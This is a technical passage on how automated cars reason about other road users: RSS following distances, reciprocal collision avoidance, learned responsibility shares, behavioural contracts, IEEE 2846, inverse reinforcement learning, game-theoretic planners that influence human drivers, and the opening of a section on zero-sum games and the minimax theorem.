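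RSS guarantees that a compliant car won't cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to rule that out is not to drive.

This makes a large difference for pedestrians. In the previous section, a car had to slow to 4 metres per second to pass someone standing a metre from the lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suppose that a person standing on a residential street might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, then notice the car and slow to a stop at the same rate. The person would move half a metre in total, so a car that keeps more than half a metre away doesn't have to slow down. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If someone steps out too late for the car to stop, the car isn't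 responsible, but this doesn't make the pedestrian any safer.

### The following distance

A rear car travels at speed $v_r$ behind a front car at $v_f$. In the worst case that RSS allows, the front car brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ until it stops, which takes $v_f^2/(2a_{\text{max,brake}})$ metres. The rear car takes the response time $\rho$ to react and may be accelerating at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ throughout it. In that time it covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$ metres and reaches a speed of $v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$. It then brakes, perhaps only at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

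$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Comparing the positions where the cars stop is enough because the rear car brakes more gently than the front car, so once their speeds are equal, the gap shrinks until both are stationary.

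Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it accelerates at up to 3 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared or less. In the worst case, the front car stops in 25 metres, while the rear car covers 10.4 metres before it responds, reaching 21.5 metres per second, and another 57.8 metres while braking. The safe gap is therefore $10.4+57.8-25$, or about 43 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be about 68 metres, so assuming that it brakes like an ordinary car shortens the safe gap by 25 metres.

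The rear car's own braking and response time matter even more. If its guaranteed braking were 8 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap would fall to about 14 metres. If its braking stayed at 4 but its response time were one second, the gap would rise to about 63 metres. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to driving functions that run outside the car, where any network delay adds to the response time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) includes a machine-checked proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that vehicles obeying the car-following rule don't collide.

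For cars that meet head-on, RSS requires both to brake, and the safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances. With the same figures and both cars at 10 metres per second, the gap is about 44 metres. It would be about 73 metres if the planner had to allow for B accelerating the whole time. Once the cars have stopped, each may stay where it is or reverse.

### Splitting the correction between robots

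Robots that run the same software can divide the work of avoiding each other more exactly. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha introduced *reciprocal velocity obstacles* in 2008, and a refinement called ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) is now widely known. A velocity obstacle is the set of relative velocities that would make two robots collide within a given time. If their current relative velocity lies in this set, robot A finds the smallest change $\mathbf u$ that would take it out, and makes half of that change. B does the same calculation, gets the opposite vector and makes the other half. In symbols, A's new velocity $\mathbf v$ must satisfy

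$$\left(\mathbf v-(\mathbf v_A+\tfrac12\mathbf u)\right)\cdot\mathbf n\ \ge 0,$$

where $\mathbf n$ points straight out of the set. Each neighbour adds one such condition, and A picks the velocity closest to the one it wanted that meets them all.

Two metre-wide robots drive towards each other from 10 metres apart, each at 1 metre per second. Their paths are parallel, with centre lines 0.6 metres apart, so in five seconds they would overlap by 0.4 metres. The smallest correction is a combined sideways velocity of about 0.08 metres per second. Each robot makes half of the correction and shifts 20 centimetres, so they just clear each other.

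If B ignores A, A can still make nearly all of the correction alone. Its first adjustment covers half, and each later one covers half of what remains. After four rounds A has made 94 percent of the correction, which takes under half a second if it recomputes ten times a second. An uncooperative partner therefore matters mainly at close range. A passage with no room to sidestep is a different problem, because each robot makes its half of the correction by slowing down, and neither gets through.

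### Unequal shares

Drivers don't split the effort of avoiding collisions evenly, since each does much more to avoid the car ahead than the car behind. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) build unequal shares into a control barrier function in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*.

A simplified narrow street shows how it works. Let the function $h$ be the gap $r$ between the cars, and let each car set its speed directly. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the constraint $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$ becomes $v_A+v_B\le r$. At a gap of 10 metres, the two speeds may add up to 10 metres per second. To enforce this without a central controller, each car keeps to its own limit:

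$$v_A\le \tfrac r2-\gamma_A,\qquad v_B\le \tfrac r2-\gamma_B.$$

A positive $\gamma$ gives a car more than half the responsibility. Cosner and colleagues prove that the cars stay safe as long as $\gamma_A+\gamma_B\ge0$. With equal shares, each may drive at 5. If $\gamma_A=2$ and $\gamma_B=-2$, A may drive at 3 and B at 7. At a gap of 4 metres, A must stop, and at any smaller gap it must reverse while B may still creep forward.

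A share can therefore determine which car backs up. But the theorem also holds with the roles reversed. If each car believes the other has the larger share, both drive at 7 metres per second, and the total of 14 breaks the constraint. A worst-case filter avoids this by subtracting B's top speed, but if B could drive at 15 metres per second, A would already have to reverse at a gap of 10 metres.

Cosner and colleagues learned the shares from recordings of human drivers in Boston. They looked for the largest responsibilities consistent with what the drivers did, which is one way to deal with not knowing whether a driver slowed down to stay safe or simply wanted to go slower. The learned shares matched intuition. A car behind another had more responsibility than the car in front, and a car stopped at an intersection had a duty not to interfere with one already crossing.

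They then tested the shares in 120 simulated ten-second scenes, using a planner that accelerated too much so that the filter had something to correct.

| Filter | Safety violations | Time off the road | Distance score | Human actions that broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.83% | 1.48% | 290 | 44% |
| Even split | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 | 8% |
| Learned shares | 0.83% | 0.54% | 308 | 10% |

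The safety figures correspond to one scene against three, out of 120, which is too few to rank the filters. The last column is more informative, because it shows that the worst-case filter would have rejected 44 percent of what real drivers did. A car using it would therefore often behave in ways that other drivers don't expect.

On a narrow street, sometimes A gives way and sometimes B does, so a single learned share per scene can average out to an even split that neither driver would choose. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) therefore learns a probability distribution over shares. The paper first tests this on synthetic data in which two agents approach each other in a corridor, with one agent doing most of the avoiding half the time and the other doing most of it the rest of the time. The model recovered both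 patterns. On five minutes of recorded traffic at an intersection, it gave two possible outcomes for a car that had just arrived, then settled on that car giving way to one that had been there longer.

These shares predict drivers' movements much better than assuming that everyone drives as they would alone. But the predictions were off by more than a metre in 9 or 10 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent for the same kind of network predicting movements directly. Remy and colleagues accept the lower accuracy because shares are easier to interpret. Their model also takes nearly half a second to run, which is a long time for a safety filter. And a 50:50 distribution gives A no new information about whether B will yield.

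### Behavioural contracts

A *behavioural contract* goes further by requiring all agents to choose their actions by the same procedure. Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) proposed such contracts in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*. Each car guarantees certain behaviour and may assume it of the others, so when something goes wrong, investigators can look for the car that broke the contract. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a full protocol for cars on a grid of streets in *Rules of the Road*, and proved that it ensures both safety and progress. They note that RSS does not guarantee progress.

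Every car's backup plan is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. No car may take an action that would make its own or another car's backup plan unsafe. If all the backup plans are safe at the start, they stay safe at every step, and no cars collide. Within these limits, a car ranks its possible actions by ten ordered specifications, such as obeying traffic lights and making progress, and picks the best as its intended action.

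Cars ahead have precedence over cars behind. When one car's lane change conflicts with another's plans, the car with the most tokens wins, and identification numbers break ties. A car gains a token for each step in which it makes no forward progress and loses all its tokens when it moves forward. A car that keeps losing collects tokens until it wins, so no car waits forever.

The proof of progress requires that:

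- all cars follow the protocol, and their messages always arrive without errors;
- every intersection has traffic lights;
- traffic is sparse enough that cars can't fill the smallest loop of road, where each would wait for the one ahead.

Cai and colleagues simulated three road layouts 100 times each and saw no collisions. They also saw no deadlock, even with more cars than the proof allows. Between 36 and 77 percent of the cars had reached their destinations by the end of the runs, depending on the layout. New cars kept entering, so these figures don't show how much the protocol slowed traffic.

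### What IEEE 2846 standardises

All these methods need a list of what other road users might reasonably do. The standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) provides one for automated driving. It defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For each common scenario it covers, the standard specifies which limits on other road users' movement a safety model must take into account. When the automated vehicle is following another car, for instance, the model must include a maximum for that car's braking. For an oncoming vehicle, it must include a maximum acceleration, a minimum braking rate and a limit on heading angle.

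The standard gives these limits as symbols and doesn't set their values, so two companies can both comply while assuming quite different things about each other. It also doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE's working group states that compliance doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

The standard dates from April 2022 and is still active. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives step-by-step guidance on choosing and validating the values. In May 2026, IEEE (2026) reported that an amendment covering more scenarios and road users was on sale as an approved draft and that the formal version was due that summer. The working group's eight voting companies were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox, so neither Mobileye nor Tesla had a vote.

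### Who picks the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher value for the front car's braking makes the assumption hold more often but lengthens the gap. An infinite value gives the 68 metres calculated above, and they say traffic can't flow normally under such a rule. They want regulators to choose the values, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others.

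Regulators had barely begun to put numbers on such assumptions by early 2022, and IEEE found only two relevant figures. German rules allowed an automated car to assume that the car in front would brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping classed any braking above 5 metres per second squared by the system itself as an emergency manoeuvre. Limits for pedestrians are even harder to set. IEEE's literature review found that jaywalkers in one study averaged 1.8 metres per second and reached 4.6 at most, while another study recorded running speeds of up to 12.4 metres per second. A standard based on that top speed would be nearly as cautious as worst-case planning.

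A slightly wrong assumption does not always cause a crash. If the front car in the earlier example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the 43-metre gap is 5 metres too short, and a rear car that brakes at only 4 hits the front car at about 6 metres per second. But a rear car that can brake at 8 stops with 24 metres to spare, and the fifth rule requires it to brake harder if that avoids the crash.

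A slippery road is a more serious problem, because it removes that reserve. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that variable and uncertain conditions make it hard for RSS to keep cars safe without restricting them too much. If the rear car can count on braking at only 2 metres per second squared because there may be wet leaves under its tyres, while the front car may be on dry tarmac, the safe gap grows to about 100 metres. Few drivers would leave that much room, and other cars would soon fill it.

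### When the other driver breaks the rules

RSS's claim that no collision occurs holds only if everyone follows the rules, and human drivers often don't. When another driver breaks them, a compliant car has to look for an evasive manoeuvre, and RSS assumes that the other car will keep its present acceleration until it stops. This is a crude intention model that ignores how the other driver might react.

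Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no planner can guarantee safety against everyone, and that human drivers depend on the same assumptions. If a car's assumptions were stated in advance, regulators could at least check them. *Vision Zero* (2019) goes further and proposes building a variant of RSS into driver-assistance systems, so that human-driven cars also brake early enough to comply. This could make rear-end crashes much rarer as more cars have such systems, but it doesn't help with a child who runs into the road.

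Contracts are more fragile, because both of Cai and colleagues' proofs fail if even one car follows a different protocol. Cai and colleagues' protocol also relies on cars reporting their token counts honestly. A company whose cars overstated their counts would win every conflict, and its competitors would have a reason to do the same.

RSS can also blame the wrong car. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points to cases where other road users benefit when a vehicle departs from its proper response. On the narrow street, for example, suppose A and B have stopped nose to nose, a metre or two apart, with a space between the parked cars just ahead of A. If A pulls forward into the space, B can pass. But after an oncoming stop, RSS allows A only to stay put or reverse, so pulling forward breaks the rules.

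### Who backs up?

RSS has no rule for which car goes first when two meet between rows of parked cars. Where roads cross, it gives one route priority, and a car on the other route has to be able to stop before entering. When cars meet on the same road, the car facing the wrong way for its lane should brake harder. Between parked cars, both may be partly on the wrong side. Both then stop, and they have complied fully with RSS even if neither moves again.

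Traffic law settles some cases where two cars meet on a narrow road. California's vehicle code requires the driver going downhill to yield on a slope too narrow for two, and to back up if necessary. Britain's Highway Code gives similar advice for single-track roads. On a flat street, where there is no uphill driver to yield to, the sensible choice depends on details that are hard to write into a general rule, such as which car is closer to a gap, whether one has a queue behind it, and whether one is towing a trailer. Drivers usually settle it with a wave or a flash of the headlights.

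A token rule like Cai and colleagues' would also settle it by letting the car that had waited longer go first and using identification numbers to break ties. But in their protocol, cars send requests only to cars with the same heading, so it would have to be extended to cover oncoming cars. Companies would also have to agree on the messages, and human drivers would need some other way to show how long they had been waiting.

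## Predicting what another driver wants and how it will respond

When no rule settles who should back up, drivers watch each other and guess what the other will do. If the oncoming car slows a little, most people take it as an offer to give way. An intention model lets a planner make similar guesses, and the narrow-street table shows how accurate those guesses must be.

With those payoffs, going is better for A than waiting only if B's chance of going is below 2/13, or about 15 percent. If A's model estimates that chance at 5 percent, A expects 1.4 points from going and 0.05 from waiting, so it goes. If B's true chance of going is 30 percent, the expected payoff is −1.6 points for going and 0.3 for waiting. A's choice was sensible given its model, but A will crash in three meetings out of ten instead of the one in twenty it expected.

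If a crash has the more realistic payoff of −1,000, the model has to be much better. The break-even chance of B going is then about 0.2 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the real chance is below that, a designer would need about 1,500 comparable meetings in which the other car never went.

### Forecasting first, planning second

The usual design has two stages. A predictor uses the recent positions of each nearby car and a map of the lanes to forecast a few possible paths for that car, with a probability for each. A planner then generates possible paths for its own car, discards those that would collide with another car on a forecast path, and picks the best of the rest. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, call this the human-leader approach, because the car fits its plan around a forecast that the plan cannot change.

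Crude forecasts work well in ordinary traffic. SPDM, a planner that assumes every other car will hold its speed, scored 88.5 out of 100 on 1,118 simulated scenes taken from recorded driving. In 30 scenes that required changing lanes among other traffic, it scored 63.4.

Lane changes are harder because other drivers react to them, and a separate forecast for each car averages over those reactions. Suppose that in past recordings, drivers in B's position went 5 percent of the time when the other car had already started into the narrow stretch, and 55 percent of the time when it held back. If the two situations were equally common, the forecast is 30 percent and A waits. A planner that uses the 5 percent figure for going and the 55 percent figure for waiting scores going at 1.4 points and waiting at 0.55, so A goes.

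That planner gets through more often, but its safety now depends on the 5 percent estimate being right. If B is looking at a phone this time, A's move has no effect on B, whose chance of going may still be 30 percent. A has then made the dangerous mistake described at the start of this section.

Excessive caution has risks too. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of Californian crashes involving automated cars. In 57 percent of them, a human driver rear-ended the automated car, often because it did something the driver didn't expect.

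### Learning what drivers care about

Recordings can't cover every move A might make, so to predict B's response to a new one, a planner needs a model of why drivers act as they do. The common approach is to assume that a driver picks the plan with the highest score on a *reward function*, a weighted sum of things drivers care about. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) used five: distance from the edge of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading and distance from other cars.

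*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the weights from recorded driving. It has to allow for the fact that people don't always choose the best plan, so it usually assumes

$$P(\text{plan})\ \propto\ e^{\beta R(\text{plan})},$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the driver picks a high-scoring plan. Such a driver makes a *noisy best response*. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

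On the narrow street, if A has already started into the gap, B scores 1 by waiting and −10 by going. B therefore goes with probability $1/(1+e^{11\beta})$. That is 6 percent if $\beta$ is 0.25 and 25 percent if $\beta$ is 0.1, so A should go in the first case and wait in the second. Inverse reinforcement learning does this calculation in reverse. If drivers in B's position went 6 percent of the time, the reward gap multiplied by $\beta$ must be about 2.75.

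The recordings reveal only the product of how much a driver minds crashing and how likely the driver is to notice the other car. An anxious driver who often fails to notice the other car could therefore leave the same record as an attentive driver who minds crashes less, but the two would react very differently if A edged forward.

Sadigh learned the weights from a single person in a driving simulator. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied the same kind of method to recordings of real highway traffic, assuming that drivers think up several plans, evaluate them and select one. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that inverse reinforcement learning needs a lot of data (32 million samples in one case), is sensitive to noise, and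 learns rewards that fit the training scenes too closely. It concludes that the method works only in simple, sparse traffic.

### Planning through the other driver's response

Dragan's car that merged in front of people and backed up at intersections came from Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Their planner treats the human as a follower, which means solving one optimisation inside another. Here $u_R$ is the robot car's plan, $u_H$ is the human's, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their rewards:

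$$u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R,u_H),\qquad u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\,u_H^*(u_R)\big).$$

To improve a plan step by step, the planner needs to know how much the human's response shifts when the plan shifts slightly. At the human's best response, the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $u_H$ is zero. It must still be zero after the robot's plan changes a little, which gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

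Suppose B wants to drive at 10 metres per second but thinks it should drive 1 metre per second slower for every metre that A has edged into the narrow stretch. If B's reward is $-(v-10)^2-(v-10+u)^2$, where $v$ is B's speed and $u$ is how far A has edged in, B's best speed is $10-u/2$. The formula also gives a slope of −1/2, so A can slow B by half a metre per second for each metre A moves forward.

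Ten people with driving licences then drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator. In the control condition, the robot car's reward covered only its own safety and speed. In the experimental condition, the reward also included an effect on the person. The researchers tried this in three scenes:

- The car merged in front of people to slow them down. They drove significantly slower than in the control condition.
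- It straddled two lanes to push them into the third. They moved left or right, whichever the reward asked for.
- At an intersection, the reward favoured letting the person cross first. Significantly more people did so.

People moved in the intended direction, but less precisely than the simulated driver the planner used as its model. The experiment measured only whether the car could produce an effect it had been told to produce. Sadigh says the human model would not work in adversarial situations, since it assumes that people take the robot's plan as given and respond to it.

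### Finding out what kind of driver it is

One set of weights cannot describe every driver, so Sadigh extended the method to estimate the driver's type during the encounter. The planner starts with a probability for each type and updates it after each action $u_H$:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)\ \propto\ b(\theta)\,P(u_H\mid x,u_R,\theta).$$

Here $b(\theta)$ is the probability of type $\theta$, and $x$ is the state of the scene. The planner also gets a reward for reducing its uncertainty, so it sometimes makes a move mainly to see how the other driver reacts.

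On the narrow street, suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If A edges forward, an attentive driver brakes 95 percent of the time and a distracted one 30 percent. If A then goes, an attentive driver goes too 5 percent of the time and a distracted one 70 percent. Before A edges forward, the chance that B goes is 37.5 percent. If A edges forward and B brakes, the probability that B is attentive rises to 76 percent, but the chance that B goes is still about 21 percent, above the break-even figure. If A edges forward again and B brakes again, that chance falls to 11 percent, and A can go. This calculation treats the two reactions as independent, which may overstate the evidence from the second one, since B could brake both times for the same unrelated reason, such as a pothole.

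In simulations and a user study, Sadigh's probing car distinguished attentive from distracted drivers significantly more accurately than a car that only watched. The model represented a distracted driver as an ordinary driver who put less weight on avoiding collisions.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) explains why an automated car may not learn what another driver wants just by watching. If the car is in front of a person who would like to go faster and only watches, it concludes that the person wants to drive at the car's speed. In the simulation, the car tests how fast the driver wants to go, and if this is above a cutoff, such as 23 metres per second, it guides the driver towards another lane.

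### How much a driver cares about others

Schwarting and colleagues describe a driver's attitude to others with one number, *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology of how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. It is an angle $\varphi$ that combines the driver's own reward with the other driver's:

$$g_1=\cos(\varphi)\,r_1+\sin(\varphi)\,r_2.$$

An egoistic driver, at $\varphi=0$, counts only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45 degrees, counts both equally, and an altruistic one, at 90 degrees, counts only the other's. A competitive driver, at −45 degrees, wants to do better than the other. According to the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about 40 percent of people are individualistic and 50 percent prosocial.

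Applied to the narrow-street payoffs, the formula changes how sure B has to be that A will wait before B goes:

| B's orientation | Angle | B goes if A's chance of going is below |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 7.7% |
| Prosocial | 45° | 11.5% |
| Egoistic | 0° | 15.4% |
| Competitive | −45° | any value |

Even an altruist goes if A is almost certain to wait, because a standoff would hurt A too. A purely competitive driver always goes, because yielding would leave B worse off than A, while a crash would hurt both equally.

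The planner estimates the angle by predicting a path for each of several values and checking which path best matches what the driver does. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on a Californian highway, against a baseline that modelled each driver alone. Modelling the merge as a game between purely selfish drivers cut the mean squared error in predicted position by 5 percent. Using the best fixed orientation cut it by 18 percent, and estimating each driver's orientation during the merge cut it by 25 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from modelling how much drivers care about each other rather than from modelling them as players in a game. A 25 percent cut in squared error reduces the typical distance error by only about 13 percent, and these figures don't measure how often the model correctly predicted who would yield.

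Merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged among. A driver's angle therefore seems to depend partly on the situation, which is a reason to estimate it again each time.

Chandra and colleagues use a different number, the driver's tolerance for risk, which they estimate from behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and weaving. When their planner assumed that every driver was risk-neutral, its error in the closest distance between cars was 10 percent larger. The human driver in their tests controlled a simulated car with a keyboard.

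### "I think that you think"

So far, A has reasoned about B's response while B has taken A's plan as given. If B reasons about A in the same way, A has to predict what B predicts about A, and so on without end, so every planner needs some way to cut off the recursion.

*Level-k reasoning* stops after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 driver doesn't think about others. A level-1 driver plays the best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver plays the best response to a level-1 driver, and so on. If a level-0 driver on the narrow street simply keeps going, level 1 waits, level 2 goes and level 3 waits. Two drivers at neighbouring levels pass without trouble, but two level-1 drivers both wait, and two level-2 drivers crash because each expects the other to wait. If a level-0 driver instead stops when unsure, level 1 goes, level 2 waits and level 3 goes.

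Researchers have used these levels to represent different types of human driver. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* cites earlier work that computed level-k policies in advance with reinforcement learning, so that a simulator could run many cars with little computation.

The main model in that paper is a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which one car has the advantage of moving first. Drivers react with a delay, so the follower can't see what the leader is currently doing and picks the maximin action. The leader knows this and plans accordingly. On the narrow street, the follower waits and the leader goes. The car closer to the intersection leads. In a tie, the car on the right leads, and if that doesn't settle it, a car going straight leads a car that is turning.

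Solving these games takes much more computation as cars are added. If each car chooses among 11 possible paths, two cars have 121 combinations, six have 1.8 million and ten have 26 billion. The leader-follower model therefore treats the cars in pairs. Each car scores every action against one neighbour at a time and keeps the worst score, so ten cars need about 5,400 combinations in total. The researchers used this method to simulate up to ten cars at an intersection.

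A planner can also look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans that further rounds of "I think that you think" would not change. The simplest solver is *iterative best response*. It holds B's plan fixed and finds A's best response, then holds that fixed and finds B's, and repeats until neither plan changes. The initial forecast for B can determine which equilibrium the solver finds. If the forecast gives B a 5 percent chance of going, A's best response is to go, B's is to wait, and the loop stops there. If the forecast is 30 percent, A waits, B goes, and the loop stops at the other equilibrium.

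Chandra and colleagues use a faster method that depends on simplified equations. If each car's equations of motion are linear and its costs are quadratic, its equilibrium strategy is a linear rule that the solver can compute backwards from the end of the plan.

### Two planners from 2025

Distelzweig and colleagues combined iterative best response with a modern predictor. Their planner considers 128 possible paths for its own car and five for each car nearby, over four seconds. It doesn't invent new paths during the game. Instead, it changes the weight $w$ of each path in every round:

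$$w_{\text{new}}=w\,e^{cR}.$$

$R$ is the path's reward given the current weights of the other cars' paths, and it falls if the path leads to a collision or comes too close to another car. For each other car, $c$ is the planner's confidence that the game describes its driver. The planner lowers $c$ if the original forecast predicted where the driver went more accurately than the game did. When $c$ is near zero, the planner goes back to forecasting first and then planning.

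In the 30 lane-change scenes, with simulated traffic that had learned from human driving, the planner scored 70.0 and SPDM scored 63.4. The planner did slightly worse on routine driving, scoring 87.4 against 88.5 on one benchmark and 86.5 against 89.5 on another.

Most of the benefit came from the first round. In a separate test on randomly chosen scenes, one round raised the overall score from 61.9 to 89.9, mainly because the car made much more progress. Its score for avoiding collisions fell from 99.3 to 98.0 but mostly recovered by the tenth round. Ten rounds increased the computing time from 172 to 257 milliseconds, which is slow for a simulator that replans every 100 milliseconds.

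*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) describes a planner that tries to persuade the other driver to follow. The simulated driver begins as a leader or a follower and watches how the automated car moves. If the car looks more like a leader, the driver may switch to following. The planner takes this into account and drives like a leader for long enough to bring about the switch.

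An automated car and a human-driven car approached an intersection from about 20 metres away at about 4 metres per second. He and colleagues ran each case 1,000 times. When the human started as a leader and the automated car played its own role in the game, the automated car never went first. When it tried to persuade the human driver instead, it went first in 87.8 percent of runs, and there were no collisions.

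The result depends heavily on the probability the planner assigns to the driver switching when persuaded. In these runs the simulated driver always switched when persuaded. When the planner used a probability of 98 percent, its car went first in 78.9 percent of runs. At 95 percent, it never went first, because the planner allows at most a 2 percent risk of getting too close, and a 5 percent chance that the driver won't switch exceeds that limit.

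Overestimating the driver's willingness did much less harm in these runs. When drivers were only 30 percent likely to switch and the planner assumed 100 percent, its car still went first in 78.1 percent of runs without a collision, probably because drivers who didn't switch at one moment could still do so later. But the simulated drivers followed the same role-switching rules as the planner's model, and the test didn't include drivers who were on the phone or disliked being pushed.

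### Models that are too sure

A planner that relies on a wrong model of another driver is more dangerous than one with no model. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* argues that researchers still lack basic knowledge of how two drivers influence each other moment by moment, for example during a merge. A model can fit past merges well and still be wrong about why one driver gave way.

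The usual response is to have the planner detect when its model is failing. Distelzweig and colleagues' confidence term does this, and it gave cars more time to spare before a potential collision, particularly in lane changes. But the term is based on the driver's last few moments of behaviour, so someone who was attentive until a second ago and has just looked down gets a high confidence score. Designers can also back the model with limits that hold even when it is wrong.

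### Both cars choosing the same equilibrium

A planner that solves a game still has to decide which solution the other driver has in mind. Distelzweig and colleagues encountered this problem when they replaced their predictor with one that forecasts all cars together, and the score on 80 difficult scenes dropped from 55.6 to 49.4. Their explanation is that a joint forecast already fixes who yields to whom, whereas separate forecasts let the planner pick the outcome that suits its own car.

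That works if the other car accepts the choice. Suppose the loop on the narrow street starts with both cars waiting. Whichever car the solver updates first will then go, and Distelzweig and colleagues always update their own car first. If B's planner does the same, each car computes a valid equilibrium in which it goes and the other waits, and they crash or brake hard.

Traffic conventions help by assigning the leader and follower roles in advance, but they don't cover every case. When four cars reach a four-way intersection at the same moment, each is the leader of one neighbour and the follower of another. The cars must then exchange some further signal to choose an equilibrium during the encounter.

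### Steering people

A car that plans using predictions of how people will respond to it can manipulate them. In the 2023 simulation with the fast driver, for example, the automated car brakes in front of the human to block them, so that they change lanes.

One reply is that human drivers do this all the time, for example when they nudge into a lane while merging to make someone open a gap. In the simulation, the lane change also helps the faster driver get past. But this reply doesn't justify a car slowing people down just because its reward function includes their speed, as in the 2016 experiment. Whether the driver would agree to the outcome seems a better test than whether the car influenced them.

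Influence also wears off with repeated encounters. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) had people meet such a car repeatedly, either online or in a driving simulator. Online participants, who chose whether to yield to the car or pass it, passed significantly more often by the end. Drivers in the simulator got significantly further along the road in their last encounter than in their first, though the car was trying to slow them down. People in the roundabout scene rarely yielded at all, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

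In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), online users learned to ignore the automated car, and in-person drivers learned to anticipate and avoid it. Participants had first practised without automated cars until they scored like experts, so the change probably wasn't just from getting used to the simulator. This adaptation gives people some protection against manipulation, but it also means that a response model goes out of date as people get to know the cars that use it. Someone who understands the model can go further and exploit it, as players do in competitive games.

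### Human models and automated cars

An intention model trained on human drivers may mispredict a car that no human is driving. Distelzweig and colleagues' results give an idea of how much this matters. They tested their planner in simulated traffic where the other cars had learned to drive from human data, and again where the other cars followed a simple rule for keeping their distance and speed.

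When predicting a tenth of a second ahead, the learned predictor was less accurate than assuming constant speed in both kinds of traffic, and the gap was larger with rule-following cars. In lane changes, the planner beat SPDM by 6.6 points among human-like cars but scored lower among rule-following cars, at 81.2 to SPDM's 84.1. Its score rose to 84.5, slightly above SPDM's, once the researchers discarded any path that looked unsafe under the constant-speed assumption.

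Real automated cars are far more complicated than a distance-keeping rule, so these numbers are weak evidence of how a robotaxi would fare against another company's. A company could record its competitors' cars and train on them, and their behaviour may be more regular than people's. But a software update can change every car in a fleet overnight, while human drivers in a city change slowly. On the narrow street, B's fleet might have given way to A in 1,500 meetings in a row, and that record could still be of little use in predicting what the version installed this morning will do.

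## Games: when modelling an opponent pays and when it can be exploited

The harm from an out-of-date model depends on the kind of game. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can do reasonably well against any opponent without a model. This doesn't hold in the narrow-street example, where both cars lose from a crash.

### When one player's gain is the other's loss

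Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem* for them. If each player has a finite number of options and may choose among them at random, then

$$\max_{\sigma_A}\min_{\sigma_B}u_A(\sigma_A,\sigma_B)=\min_{\sigma_B}\max_{\sigma_A}u_A(\sigma_A,\sigma_B)=v.$$

Here $u_A$ is A's average payoff, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the two players' strategies. The left-hand side is the most A can guarantee if B knows A's strategy and picks the most harmful reply. The middle is the least B can hold A to if A knows B's strategy. By the theorem, both equal $v$, called the value of the game.

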